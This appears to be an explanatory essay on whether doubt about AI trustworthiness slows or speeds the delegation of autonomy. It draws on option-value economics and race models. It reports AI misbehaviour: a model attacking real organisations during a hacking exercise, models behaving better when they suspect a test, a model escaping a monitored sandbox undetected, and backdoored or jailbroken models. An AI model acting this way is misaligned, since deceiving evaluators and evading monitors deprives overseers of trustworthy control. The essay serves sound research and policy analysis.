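# Does uncertainty about whether AI models can be trusted slow or speed the delegation of autonomy to them?

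## What delegating autonomy means and why trust in a model stays uncertain

Delegating autonomy to an AI system means letting it take actions that no person approves first. These systems are mostly AI agents, which are programs built around a large language model that can run commands, browse the web or operate other software, and can work through many steps towards a goal. Companies use them to write and repair code. Armed forces face the same choice with weapons that can select a target and fire unaided. Whoever deploys such a system must do so without proof that the model is reliable, that it shares the deployer's aims or that nobody has tampered with it. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before release, write that developers "cannot yet guarantee that these systems will always behave as intended" (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and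 colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

People disagree about how doubts about a model's trustworthiness affect delegation. Some expect these doubts to make governments and companies cautious. Others think deployers will hand over control despite their doubts, because cautious deployers lose out to competitors. Still others think doubt mainly affects which systems people choose and what safeguards they add. Part of the disagreement is about words, since "delegation", "distrust" and "slow" each have several meanings.

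### Four levels of delegation

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment. For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose five levels, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a program that can only do sums has a great deal if it runs all day unsupervised. On their account, a better model gets more autonomy only if someone chooses to delegate it.

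A coarser scale will do here, graded by when a person checks an action, if anyone does.

| Level | Coding agent | Air-defence battery |
|---|---|---|
| Advice: the system recommends, a person acts | Suggests a fix, which the programmer types in | Labels a radar track as hostile; the crew aims and fires |
| Approval: the system acts once a person agrees | Proposes each command and waits for a click | Works out an engagement and waits for the operator's button |
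| Later review: the system acts, a person checks afterwards | Edits and tests code overnight; an engineer goes through the work in the morning | Fires at tracks that meet preset criteria; officers examine each engagement afterwards |
| No review: the system acts, nobody checks | Releases its own changes, which no one reads | Fires whenever the criteria are met; no one examines single engagements |

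Only later review and no review count as delegation of autonomy in the sense defined above. A level applies to an action rather than a whole system, so the same coding agent may run tests without review but need approval to release anything to customers. A missile battery's crew may have a few seconds to veto a launch. This is closer to later review than to approval, because the missile can launch without anyone's agreement. Later review is much less useful to the crew than to a programmer, who can usually undo a bad edit.

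Users can also approve most of an agent's commands without reading them, even when the agent is formally at the approval level. Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI developer Anthropic, originally asked its user before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accepted 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the agent's plans, so they did read some of what they were shown. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command, and 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. These are a vendor's figures, published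 to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check, and the testers were not working on code they cared about.

### Unreliable, misaligned or compromised

Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, borrow ideas from personnel security, the discipline that protects organisations from their own staff. They define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, based on good expectations of someone else, and trustworthiness as the qualities that would justify that trust. Delegating autonomy to a model is an act of trust, and the uncertainty is about the model's trustworthiness, which has four dimensions in the framework they use: benign intentions, integrity, competence and consistency.

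A model that lacks competence or consistency is unreliable and makes unintentional mistakes. A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer did not intend and that arose in training without an outsider's involvement. A compromised model is one that someone has secretly altered to fail or to serve another party. Martin and Mercer make the same distinction between misaligned and compromised in their list of insider traits, where they call it external influence. It separates insiders who direct themselves from those who take direction from someone else, such as a foreign state.

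Real incidents can be harder to classify. In July 2026 AISI gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise against a simulated network, with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. Confusion could explain that reasoning, which would make it a case of unreliability. Confusion explains much less well why the model also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real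 people.

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) divides compromises of AI models into sabotage, where an attacker degrades a model's performance, and subversion, where the attacker makes the model work for the attacker's ends. Sabotage is easier to notice because a less capable or slower model scores worse on ordinary benchmarks. The report cites no public case of sabotage against an AI model. In an earlier, shorter essay, Banerjee argues by analogy, mainly with Stuxnet, the malicious software that wrecked Iranian centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings. Banerjee adds that the most successful sabotage never becomes public, which is a fair point, but it makes the absence of public cases hard to interpret.

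Subversion comes in three forms, and the evidence for them is uneven.

Systematic bias is a slant, such as a political one, that runs through a model's answers. The usual example is Russia's Pravda network, about 150 websites whose millions of articles seem designed for AI companies' web crawlers. Banerjee found no good evidence that training on this material had shifted any model. One preliminary study found disinformation in only 5% of chatbot answers, mostly on subjects where reliable coverage was scarce.

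A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, and released models have had them. Grok 4 dropped its guardrails when a user typed the name of a security researcher, Pliny the Liberator, as a command, because the model was trained on posts from the social network X, where the researcher had posted many safety-breaking prompts. Banerjee classes this as an accident. Banerjee and Aarne also describe a deliberate case, in which the same researcher planted text in public code repositories that made it possible to bypass the guardrails of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. They also report an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, so the larger models did not take more documents to backdoor.

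A secret loyalty is a concealed disposition to advance one party's interests. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper by Banerjee and Aarne at the 2026 ICML conference, states that researchers can already train proof-of-concept versions into open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download and run), and that auditors who see only a model's outputs fail to detect them. Banerjee and Aarne worry most about a more ambitious version, a model that schemes for its patron across all sorts of situations without a trigger. They judged that current models lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency for this, but expected that to change soon. The late-2026 results described below suggest that situational awareness, at least, is increasing.

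### Why testing leaves doubt

Testing measures ordinary unreliability fairly well. If a model passes *n* randomly chosen tasks without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate on such tasks is below roughly 3/*n*, so 10,000 clean runs put the rate under 0.03%. But this bound covers only tasks drawn from the same pool as the tests, and whoever plants a backdoor will look for a trigger outside that pool. If the trigger appears in a fraction *q* of test inputs, the chance of encountering it at least once in *n* tests is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. When *q* is one in a million, 10,000 tests have about a 1% chance of encountering it.

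A rare trigger also limits how much the attacker can reach. Banerjee doubts that a backdoor triggered by any American codebase would survive testing before release, and points out that one triggered by an obscure phrase affects only code that contains the phrase. But an attacker who has already broken into a target could plant the phrase there. A developer might find the trigger by running the whole training set through the finished model and watching for misbehaviour, but this is expensive and works only if nobody has altered the stored data.

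A different problem is that a misaligned model may behave well because it thinks it is being tested. In AISI's December 2026 results, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of cases in one test, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic's internal measure, which counts only cases where such awareness shaped a substantive choice, came to 43% of audit transcripts for the same model, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave almost no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on behaviour.

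In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt opened with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it tentative. If it holds up, a good test score from a model of this kind depends partly on how much the test looks like a test. But Mythos 5 attacked real people while reasoning that they were simulated, so believing that nothing is real may also make a model behave worse than it otherwise would.

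A model can also be monitored while it works, and later review depends on this monitoring. Often another model is the monitor, reading the first model's actions and written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties this relies on are weakening. 凤凰网 reports that, without any written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. In AISI's least protected simulated sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor saw only actions, and the safeguards were off. The 45% also excludes the 64% of episodes in which the model refused, so it escaped undetected in about one in six episodes overall. AISI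 still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour requires long reasoning or is hard to hide.

### Low trust and uncertain trust

Two deployers may both say they do not trust a model when one is sure it is mediocre and the other has no idea whether it is excellent or dangerous. Only the second is uncertain about the model, and this difference can matter.

Suppose a completed task is worth 1 and a failed one is worth −8. Model A is known to fail 10% of the time, so each task is worth 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 on average. Model B is equally likely to be flawless or to fail 20% of the time, so its tasks are worth either 1 or 0.8 − 1.6 = −0.8 on average, and the expected value is again 0.1. A deployer who must decide once and for all and cares only about averages has no reason to prefer either. But if the deployer can find out which kind of model B is before committing, they can decline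 to use it in the bad case and lose nothing, which raises the expected value to 0.5. Testing A would add nothing, because its failure rate is already known. Uncertainty therefore makes learning valuable, and whether this slows or speeds delegation depends on where the learning comes from. It is better to wait if others will publish test results next year, and to start a trial now if only use reveals the answer.

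The spread of possible outcomes also matters when many copies run at once. A thousand copies that each fail independently on one task in a thousand produce errors at a steady rate, which an organisation can budget for. A one-in-a-thousand chance that a backdoor triggers in all of them together gives the same average number of failures but is far worse to insure against.

All of this assumes that the deployer can put probabilities on the possibilities. Economists call this risk, and use ambiguity for cases where the probabilities are unknown. A company can count an agent's coding errors and treat them as risk. It has no comparable record for hidden loyalties, or for backdoors in the Chinese open-weight models that many firms now use, so any probability it assigns to them will be close to a guess. Some decision-makers respond to ambiguity by judging each option by the worst case they find plausible.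 They would accept A, whose worst case is 0.1, and reject B, whose worst case is −0.8, though the averages are equal.

A good track record can also mislead. Martin and Mercer warn that users may over-trust a model that is nearly always right, which leaves them open to one very damaging falsehood. Evidence of competence reduces doubt about a model's reliability but does little to reduce doubt about its intentions. A deployer who treats it as evidence of good intentions will be more certain than the evidence allows.

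### What "slow" and "speed" can refer to

Delegation can be fast or slow in at least four respects, and they need not move together.

The simplest measure of how quickly autonomy is delegated is the date of adoption. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode", in which a program screens each of Claude Code's actions in place of the user, the default for individual and small-team customers. It stayed optional at first for large enterprises, so that their administrators had time to review the change. A second measure is breadth, the number of users and tasks involved. Anthropic reports that the share of projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, with coding-agent activity more than doubled between late 2025 and spring 2026. A third is permissions, meaning what the system is allowed to do. New Claude Code users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, according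 to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which also reports Anthropic's view that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. Early adopters can still be slow to grant permissions, as when an army buys an automatic air-defence battery this year but operates it manually for the next ten.

Delegation can also be measured by the safeguards that deployers skip. By Anthropic's count, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began in a mode that bypasses permission checks. An agent can have wide permissions without skipping safeguards, for example when it runs inside a sealed-off computer. Auto mode speeds up delegation on the scale above, because it takes the person out of most decisions. Measured by safeguards skipped, it slows delegation, because in Anthropic's experiment it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, most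 of which the human testers had let through.

Under any measure, the effect of uncertainty is the difference between what a deployer delegates and what it would have delegated to a model it had good reason to trust. Adoption rates alone do not show this difference. The use of agents could double every year and still be much lower than it would be if nobody had doubts, and a company may delegate very little because of cost or habit rather than distrust.

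## The case that distrust slows delegation

A company or government that doubts a model can usually delay giving it control, a decision that may be hard to reverse. If an agent deletes a customer database or passes trade secrets to a competitor, switching it off does not repair the damage. Economists have long studied choices of this kind, mostly to explain why firms hold back from investments that look profitable. Their work provides the most developed argument for expecting distrust to slow delegation.

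### The option value of waiting

In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, Pindyck (1990) shows that the usual business-school rule, to invest whenever expected returns exceed the cost, fails when a firm cannot get its money back and could invest later instead. His example is a factory that costs $800 to build and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, the expected revenue is worth $1,100 today, so building now has an expected gain of $300. Waiting a year, and building only if the price has risen, has an expected gain of $386 in today's money. The extra $86 is the option value of waiting, which is what a decision-maker gains by learning more before making a choice that is hard to reverse.

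The gain from waiting depends on how far apart the possible prices are. If next year's price were going to be $125 or $75, the factory would be worth building either way, so the firm would learn nothing useful by waiting. Building now would still be worth $300, and waiting only $273. If the price were going to be $200 or zero, waiting would be worth $636. The average price is $100 in all these cases, so only the uncertainty makes waiting more attractive. The effect can be large enough that a firm does best to wait until a project's benefits are twice its cost, according to McDonald and Siegel's *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982). Dixit and Pindyck's *The New Option View of Investment* (1995) is a short introduction to this way of thinking.

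The same reasoning applies to an AI model that someone may have secretly altered. Suppose that deployment is worth 10 if the model is sound and −100 if it is compromised, and that the chance of compromise is 5%. Deploying now is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 on average. If the deployer can wait one period and learn whether the model is sound, it will deploy only a sound one. Waiting is then worth 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 on average, or 8.55 after taking off 10% for the delay, so waiting is better. But doubt is a reason to wait only when waiting can resolve it. If the period reveals nothing, the deployer faces the same gamble, now worth only 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05, and would have done better to deploy at once.

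With these payoffs, a deployer that must choose now or never should deploy if the chance of compromise is below about 9%, but one that can learn the truth by waiting should wait if the chance is above about 1%. Between 1% and 9%, only the option of waiting holds deployment back. Above 9%, that option makes eventual deployment more likely, because a deployer without it would reject the model for good, while one that expects an answer may still end up using it.

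Waiting for a test result can be worthwhile even if the test is imperfect. Dixit and Pindyck's book *Investment under Uncertainty* is about waiting for information that is better but never complete. Suppose a test never rejects a sound model and catches a compromised one with probability *s*. Waiting for the result is then worth 4.05 + 4.5*s*, which exceeds the 4.5 from delegating immediately if the test catches more than one compromised model in ten.

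Ordinary testing may not achieve even that. If the trigger is one in a million, waiting for 10,000 tests is worth only about 4.1, and the deployer should go ahead without them. It would take about 105,000 tests to have a 10% chance of hitting the trigger. A well-hidden backdoor therefore gives a deployer less reason to wait than an easily found one, though it is no less dangerous. If the chance of compromise is high and no test can reduce the doubt, the deployer should refuse the model, and it gains nothing by delaying the decision.

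Insurance does not remove the reason to wait. In the factory example, Pindyck shows that a firm that hedges against price changes is still better off waiting, because hedging does not change the average return. Insurance that covered the loss from a compromised model at a fair premium would make the deployer's returns steadier, but their average would still be 4.5, below 8.55.

The argument assumes that the benefits lost by waiting are modest. If the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build at once, because a year's lost revenue would outweigh the chance of avoiding a mistake. In the AI example, the benefit of deployment would have to be about 53 instead of 10 to justify going ahead without the answer. That is a big difference, but models are improving quickly, and some deployers may expect gains that large.

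The argument also assumes that the opportunity will still be there later. Pindyck notes that a firm sometimes has to invest quickly to preempt a competitor, for instance when a market has room for only one firm. The risk that a rival will take the opportunity first lowers the value of waiting, and can make it better to deploy now.

### Doubts that only use can settle

A firm cannot resolve every doubt by waiting. Pindyck (1992), in *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, distinguishes two reasons a firm may not know what a project will cost. The prices of labour and materials change whether or not the firm is building, so it can learn about them by waiting. The firm may also not know how difficult the work is, which Pindyck calls technical uncertainty, and it can find out only by doing the work.

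In one of Pindyck's examples, the first phase of a project costs $1. There is then an even chance that the project is finished and an even chance that it needs another $4. The firm can find out which only by completing the first phase, so it would learn nothing by waiting. A finished project is worth $2.80. The firm should start even though the expected cost of finishing is $3, because it can walk away if the second phase turns out to be necessary. Its expected gain is 0.5 × 2.80 − 1 = $0.40.

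Pindyck applies the model to nuclear power in the 1980s, when both kinds of uncertainty were present. Utilities could not predict how hard a plant would be to build or how regulators would change the requirements during construction. Uncertainty about costs deterred them from building new plants, a large and irreversible commitment.

Doubts about AI models can be divided in a similar way. Doubt about whether a vendor's model has been compromised tends to favour waiting, because outside researchers may discover a backdoor while the customer waits. But nobody else is likely to find out whether an agent can cope with that customer's own undocumented software, so doubt about competence tends to favour starting early on a small scale.

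When the doubt is about compromise, a small trial can beat waiting, provided that the trial reveals whether the model is compromised. At a tenth of full scale, the deployment in the example above would earn 1 or lose 10, an average gain of 0.45. Full deployment of a sound model one period later would add 8.55, for a total of 9. But an attacker has reason to keep a backdoor inactive until the model has access to something valuable, and a misaligned model may behave well as long as its situation looks like a trial. A deployer that took a trial without incident as proof of soundness could then deploy a compromised model at full scale, which is the mistake that waiting is supposed to prevent.

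### When better AI means less deployment

The option argument is about when a firm deploys a model, but distrust can also affect how widely the firm deploys it. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, describes conditions in which a firm uses AI less as it becomes more capable, even though more capable models are more useful.

In Choi's model, a firm chooses how much AI to deploy and how much to spend on securing it. Its profit is

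π = (θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + *d*)] × λαθ − *d*

where

- α is deployment, meaning how broadly the firm uses AI across its organisation;
- *d* is spending on security, such as monitoring and responding to incidents;
- θ is the capability of the AI;
- μ is the organisation's readiness, such as redesigned workflows that make AI more useful without making a breach more harmful;
- λ is the severity of a breach, which is lower when the firm has good containment, for example because it keeps its data in separate compartments.

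The first two terms are the productivity gain, which levels off because AI gets harder to integrate as the firm uses it more widely. The third term is the expected loss from a breach, which is the probability of a breach, α/(α + *d*), times the damage, λαθ. The last term is security spending.

To find the best level of deployment, take security spending first. An extra unit of *d* costs 1 and reduces the expected loss by λθα²/(α + *d*)². The firm should keep spending until these are equal, which happens when α + *d* = α√(λθ). Security spending is then *d* = α(√(λθ) − 1), which is positive only if λθ is greater than 1. At that level of spending the probability of a breach is 1/√(λθ), and the expected loss is α√(λθ). Adding the security bill gives a total security cost of α(2√(λθ) − 1). Subtracting this from the productivity gain leaves

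π = [θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)]α − α²/2

which is largest when α equals the expression in square brackets. Optimal deployment is therefore θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ), the same formula that Choi gives. When λθ is 1 or less, the firm spends nothing on security and optimal deployment is μ + θ(1 − λ).

The table shows what this means for a firm with μ = 5.

| Capability (θ) | Deployment if breaches did no harm | Deployment with weak containment (λ = 4) | Deployment with better containment (λ = 1) |
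|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| 9 | 14 | 3 | 9 |

With weak containment, deployment falls from 3 to 2 as capability rises from 1 to 4, and it recovers to 3 only when capability reaches 9. Over the same range, security spending rises from 3 to 6 and then to 15. Greater capability makes each unit of deployment more productive but also makes a breach more damaging, and the second effect is larger while θ is below λ. The firm's profit at the best level of deployment is α²/2, so it falls and recovers in the same way. A firm with AI of capability 1 would turn down a free upgrade to any capability below 9. Choi calls this the sandboxing trap.

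All of this depends on the assumption that more capable systems get wider access. In Choi's model, capability raises the damage only because the firm connects its best AI to more data and gives it more authority, and its controls have not kept up. A firm that gave each system only the access its task required would not face the paradox. Choi cites surveys in which most organisations gave AI agents more privileges than necessary, but acknowledges that they do not show access growing with capability. Choi also leaves out that better AI could help with containment, for instance by spotting intrusions, which would weaken the effect.

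To compare industries, Choi uses IBM's 2024 figures for the cost of a data breach and sets λ to 1 for the global average, which puts health care at 2 and retail at 0.71. With capability and readiness both set at 2, deployment would be 4 in every industry without security risk, but the risk lowers it to 2.62 in retail and 1.00 in health care. The ranking is plausible, but setting the average breach at λ = 1 is a convention, and a different choice would change which industries face the paradox. Choi presents the numbers as illustrations, not as estimates of how much AI these industries use.

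Choi's model also concerns expected loss rather than uncertainty. The firm knows how likely a breach is and how much it would cost. If it instead thought λ was equally likely to be 1 or 7, it would act as if it were sure λ was 4, because only the average affects its expected profit. The model therefore supports the claim that low trust reduces deployment. Uncertainty itself would reduce deployment only if the firm disliked risk, in which case, as Choi notes, it would hold back more.

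Uncertainty matters once the firm can learn before it commits. At capability 4, a firm that is unsure whether λ is 1 or 7 expects a profit of 2 if it decides now. If it could find out first, it would deploy 6 when λ was 1 and nothing when λ was 7, for an average profit of 9. The difference is the option value of waiting, which is large here because the firm would not deploy at all if it knew λ was 7. Choi's model leaves this value out because it covers a single period.

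The model also leaves out rivals. Choi says competition might lead firms to adopt a frontier system even when a firm on its own would be better off with the old one.

### Leaders who keep control for themselves

Governments may hold back from delegating for reasons that have little to do with expected profit. The clearest example is the decision to launch nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that no government is likely to delegate that decision to a machine, now or in the future.

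Some of the article's reasons are about trust. Enemies could feed false data to an AI system in charge of nuclear weapons, and AI systems have a poor record of resisting such manipulation. The system would also have no real nuclear wars to learn from. In a study by King's College London, language models resorted to nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated international crises, a result unlikely to reassure a head of government.

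But the article puts more weight on politics. Leaders are confident in their own judgement and would not give up the most important decision they might ever make. In a democracy, even proposing to hand that decision to AI could end a career. Authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power, and in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission has the authority to launch. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to start a nuclear launch. According to AI Frontiers, they found this easy to agree on because neither would have considered giving AI that authority anyway. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests from China's armed forces found none for using AI in nuclear decisions.

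The wish for control extends to conventional forces. China's military has spent a decade adding AI to its targeting and drones, but its leaders want to direct operations from Beijing, with machines that follow their orders. Commanders also want control because they answer for what their weapons do and cannot plan around a weapon whose behaviour they cannot predict. A compromised or misaligned system could take away their control altogether.

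This reluctance is weaker where speed matters more. Nuclear weapons are aimed mostly at large targets chosen in advance, so AI would add little. In conventional war, forces must find and strike moving targets quickly. In the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, American forces hit more than 10,000 targets, or over 350 a day, with AI helping to track and sort them. Even if a person approved every strike, they cannot have had much time to consider each one.

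The nuclear case is good evidence that governments will sometimes refuse to delegate, but weaker evidence that distrust is the reason. A leader who wants to keep a decision will keep it even if the machine is perfectly reliable, so distrust doesn't affect how much that leader delegates. Distrust would matter more for decisions that leaders are willing to give up, such as defending a ship against incoming missiles, but there the need for speed encourages delegation. The argument also depends on leaders having time to decide. AI Frontiers warns that new hypersonic weapons could cut the time for responding to a nuclear attack from 15–30 minutes to less than ten.

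### Slow adoption where mistakes are costly

Companies care less about control for its own sake, so their caution must come from the consequences of mistakes. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Securing Intelligence* (2025) predicts that they will confine AI agents to sandboxes, sealed-off environments where an agent can do little harm. Agents need broad access to be useful, but a compromised agent's bad behaviour is hard to tell apart from its normal work. Until that changes, the article argues, companies will not let agents run complex operations at scale. It cites banks, where rules on managing model risk complicate deployment, and health-care organisations that delayed adoption as privacy standards tightened.

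The same article, however, says that companies deploy AI faster than they secure it and that their staff use unapproved tools, so those companies were not waiting to deploy it. The prediction has since had mixed results. Anthropic made auto mode the default for its smaller customers but at first left it optional for large enterprises.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader version of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factories gained little from electric power for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing new AI methods from developing products and from adopting them. Methods can improve very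 quickly while adoption stays slow.

They expect adoption to be slowest where errors can cause serious harm. A program can learn chess in hours by playing against itself, because losing a game harms nobody. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated rounds of driving and collecting data, but this took more than two decades because safety limited how far developers could expand each round. Doubt about reliability slows delegation directly in such cases, because developers can resolve it only by using the system and have to limit that use until they have resolved some of the doubt.

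Narayanan and Kapoor also think that companies will limit delegation in their own interest. They argue that companies will always be tempted to give AI systems longer tasks to complete alone, but that doing so makes the systems harder to understand and control, and the resulting risks will act as a "natural check against ceding too much control". In their view, poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business. Their main evidence is the record of four self-driving car companies. Waymo was careful and became the leader in safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025. Uber had a lax safety culture and had to sell its self-driving unit. Tesla, also aggressive, was facing lawsuits, and the outcome was still undecided when they wrote.

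Narayanan and Kapoor attribute these outcomes to safety, which is plausible for Cruise. But four companies are a small sample, and regulators took away Cruise's licence, so the case is better evidence for market forces backed by a regulator than for market forces alone. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast cars with social media, where harms are hard to trace to a product and competition led companies to neglect safety. Their argument is strongest where the failure is visible and the company responsible bears the consequences. They exclude military AI from their analysis.

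Narayanan and Kapoor also think that requiring a person to approve every action usually fails, because the person starts approving actions without checking them or because a less safe competitor wins. They prefer audits, monitoring and limits on access. They therefore expect people to keep control of AI while letting it act without prior approval and reviewing its actions later.

*AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025, reported no examples of rapid AI adoption in consequential tasks. Software development now looks like one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that AI coding assistants had become widespread among developers within one to four years of release. Many users of Anthropic's coding agent also skip its permission checks. Programmers can undo most mistakes, so this fits the theory that the risk of irreversible harm slows delegation. It fits less well when the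 agent's code is used in a bank or a hospital, where mistakes can be harder to undo.

Narayanan and Kapoor now expect more from the technology but have kept the core of their position. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announces a new research organisation, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still believe that human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years.

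This argument assumes that AI cannot remove the obstacles to its own adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out the opposing view, in which future systems adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and solve their own deployment problems. If they could do that, habit and inexperience would slow adoption much less, but legal liability and the need for regulatory approval would remain.

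Distrust is also not always a response to real danger. Kapoor and colleagues cite the resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers. Adoption can be slow for reasons other than distrust, too. In health care, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that systems which match human experts at diagnosis in research settings often need another three to five years before widespread use. Part of that time goes on regulatory approval, which exists to settle whether a system deserves trust. But hospitals would have to train their doctors and fit the system into their clinics even if nobody doubted it.

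## The case that competition overrides distrust

The deployer in the waiting example had no rival. Several authors argue that the pressure to preempt, or to act before a rival does, is strong enough to make governments and companies hand control to AI systems they have good reason to doubt.

### Adding a rival to the waiting example

In the example, deploying at once was worth 4.5 on average, and waiting to learn whether the model was sound was worth 8.55. Now suppose a rival might take the whole prize during the wait, and deploying at once would shut the rival out. If the rival's chance of taking the prize is *p*, waiting is worth 8.55(1 − *p*), which falls below 4.5 once *p* passes about 47%. If the firm that comes second also loses 10, perhaps because the rival uses its lead to poach existing customers, waiting is worth 8.55(1 − *p*) − 10*p*, which falls below 4.5 once *p* passes about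 22%.

Distrust still matters, because a deployer who doubts the model more needs a higher risk of losing the prize to justify deploying at once. The 47% figure assumed a 5% chance that the model is compromised. If that chance is 2%, a 12% risk of losing the prize is enough, and if it is 8%, the risk must be about 86%.

A rival can also push a deployer into using a model it would otherwise reject. When the deployer in the example had to choose between deploying now and never, it rejected any model with more than about a 9% chance of being compromised. If a rival is certain to take the prize when the deployer holds back, and coming second means a loss of 10, that limit doubles to about 18%, but the deployer still rejects any model above it.

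### Trading safety for speed

A competitor can also get ahead by testing less. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

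If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, all *n* teams choose the same level of safety *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to another team is worth *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/μ. But the cut also adds a risk of ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = μ/(*en*).

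With μ at 1, the chance of disaster is as follows.

| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Full enmity (*e* = 1) | 50% | 80% |
| Half enmity (*e* = 0.5) | 0% | 60% |

More teams and more enmity both make the race more dangerous, but only when skimping on safety gives a team a worthwhile lead. If μ, the importance of skill relative to corner-cutting, is at least *en*, the level of enmity times the number of teams, every team takes full precautions because it has little to gain from skimping.

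This race is more dangerous when each team knows its own capability. With two teams, full enmity and μ at 1, that knowledge raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%, because a team that knows it is weak has more reason to skimp on safety. Uncertainty about capability therefore makes the teams more careful. But in the model every team knows exactly how likely its own AI is to fail, so the result doesn't cover the effect of doubt about the AI itself.

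A later paper, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), found that information has mixed effects. In its model, states that learn about each other's capabilities may compete less if they find they are far apart, or cut safety drastically if they find they are close. Races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is enough to decide them.

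### When the side that is behind gambles

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose only once. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), two states repeatedly decide whether to deploy a risky technology or wait until they understand it better. A state's knowledge rises by chance through three levels, and at the third the technology is safe. Before then, a state can deploy the most powerful version its knowledge allows or a weaker version it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the race and more likely to cause a disaster. A disaster reduces each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race reduces the loser's payoff by *e*, again called enmity, which is less than 1.

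The laggard state can deploy only a crude version that it barely understands. If it dreads losing and the crude version has a decent chance of working, it deploys it despite the risk. If enmity is only moderate, or if the laggard is so far behind that cutting corners would not help, it holds back unless it catches up with the leader. Stafford and colleagues think Russia might trade safety for speed to match a new American weapon, but they doubt that Britain would.

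A close race can therefore be safer than a lopsided one. A desperate laggard that catches up can get the same performance from a version it understands better, so it has less need to take risks. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, catching up lowers the shared risk if the competitors are highly adversarial and the laggard was not far behind. Otherwise it raises the risk, because a laggard that had stayed out of the race now joins it.

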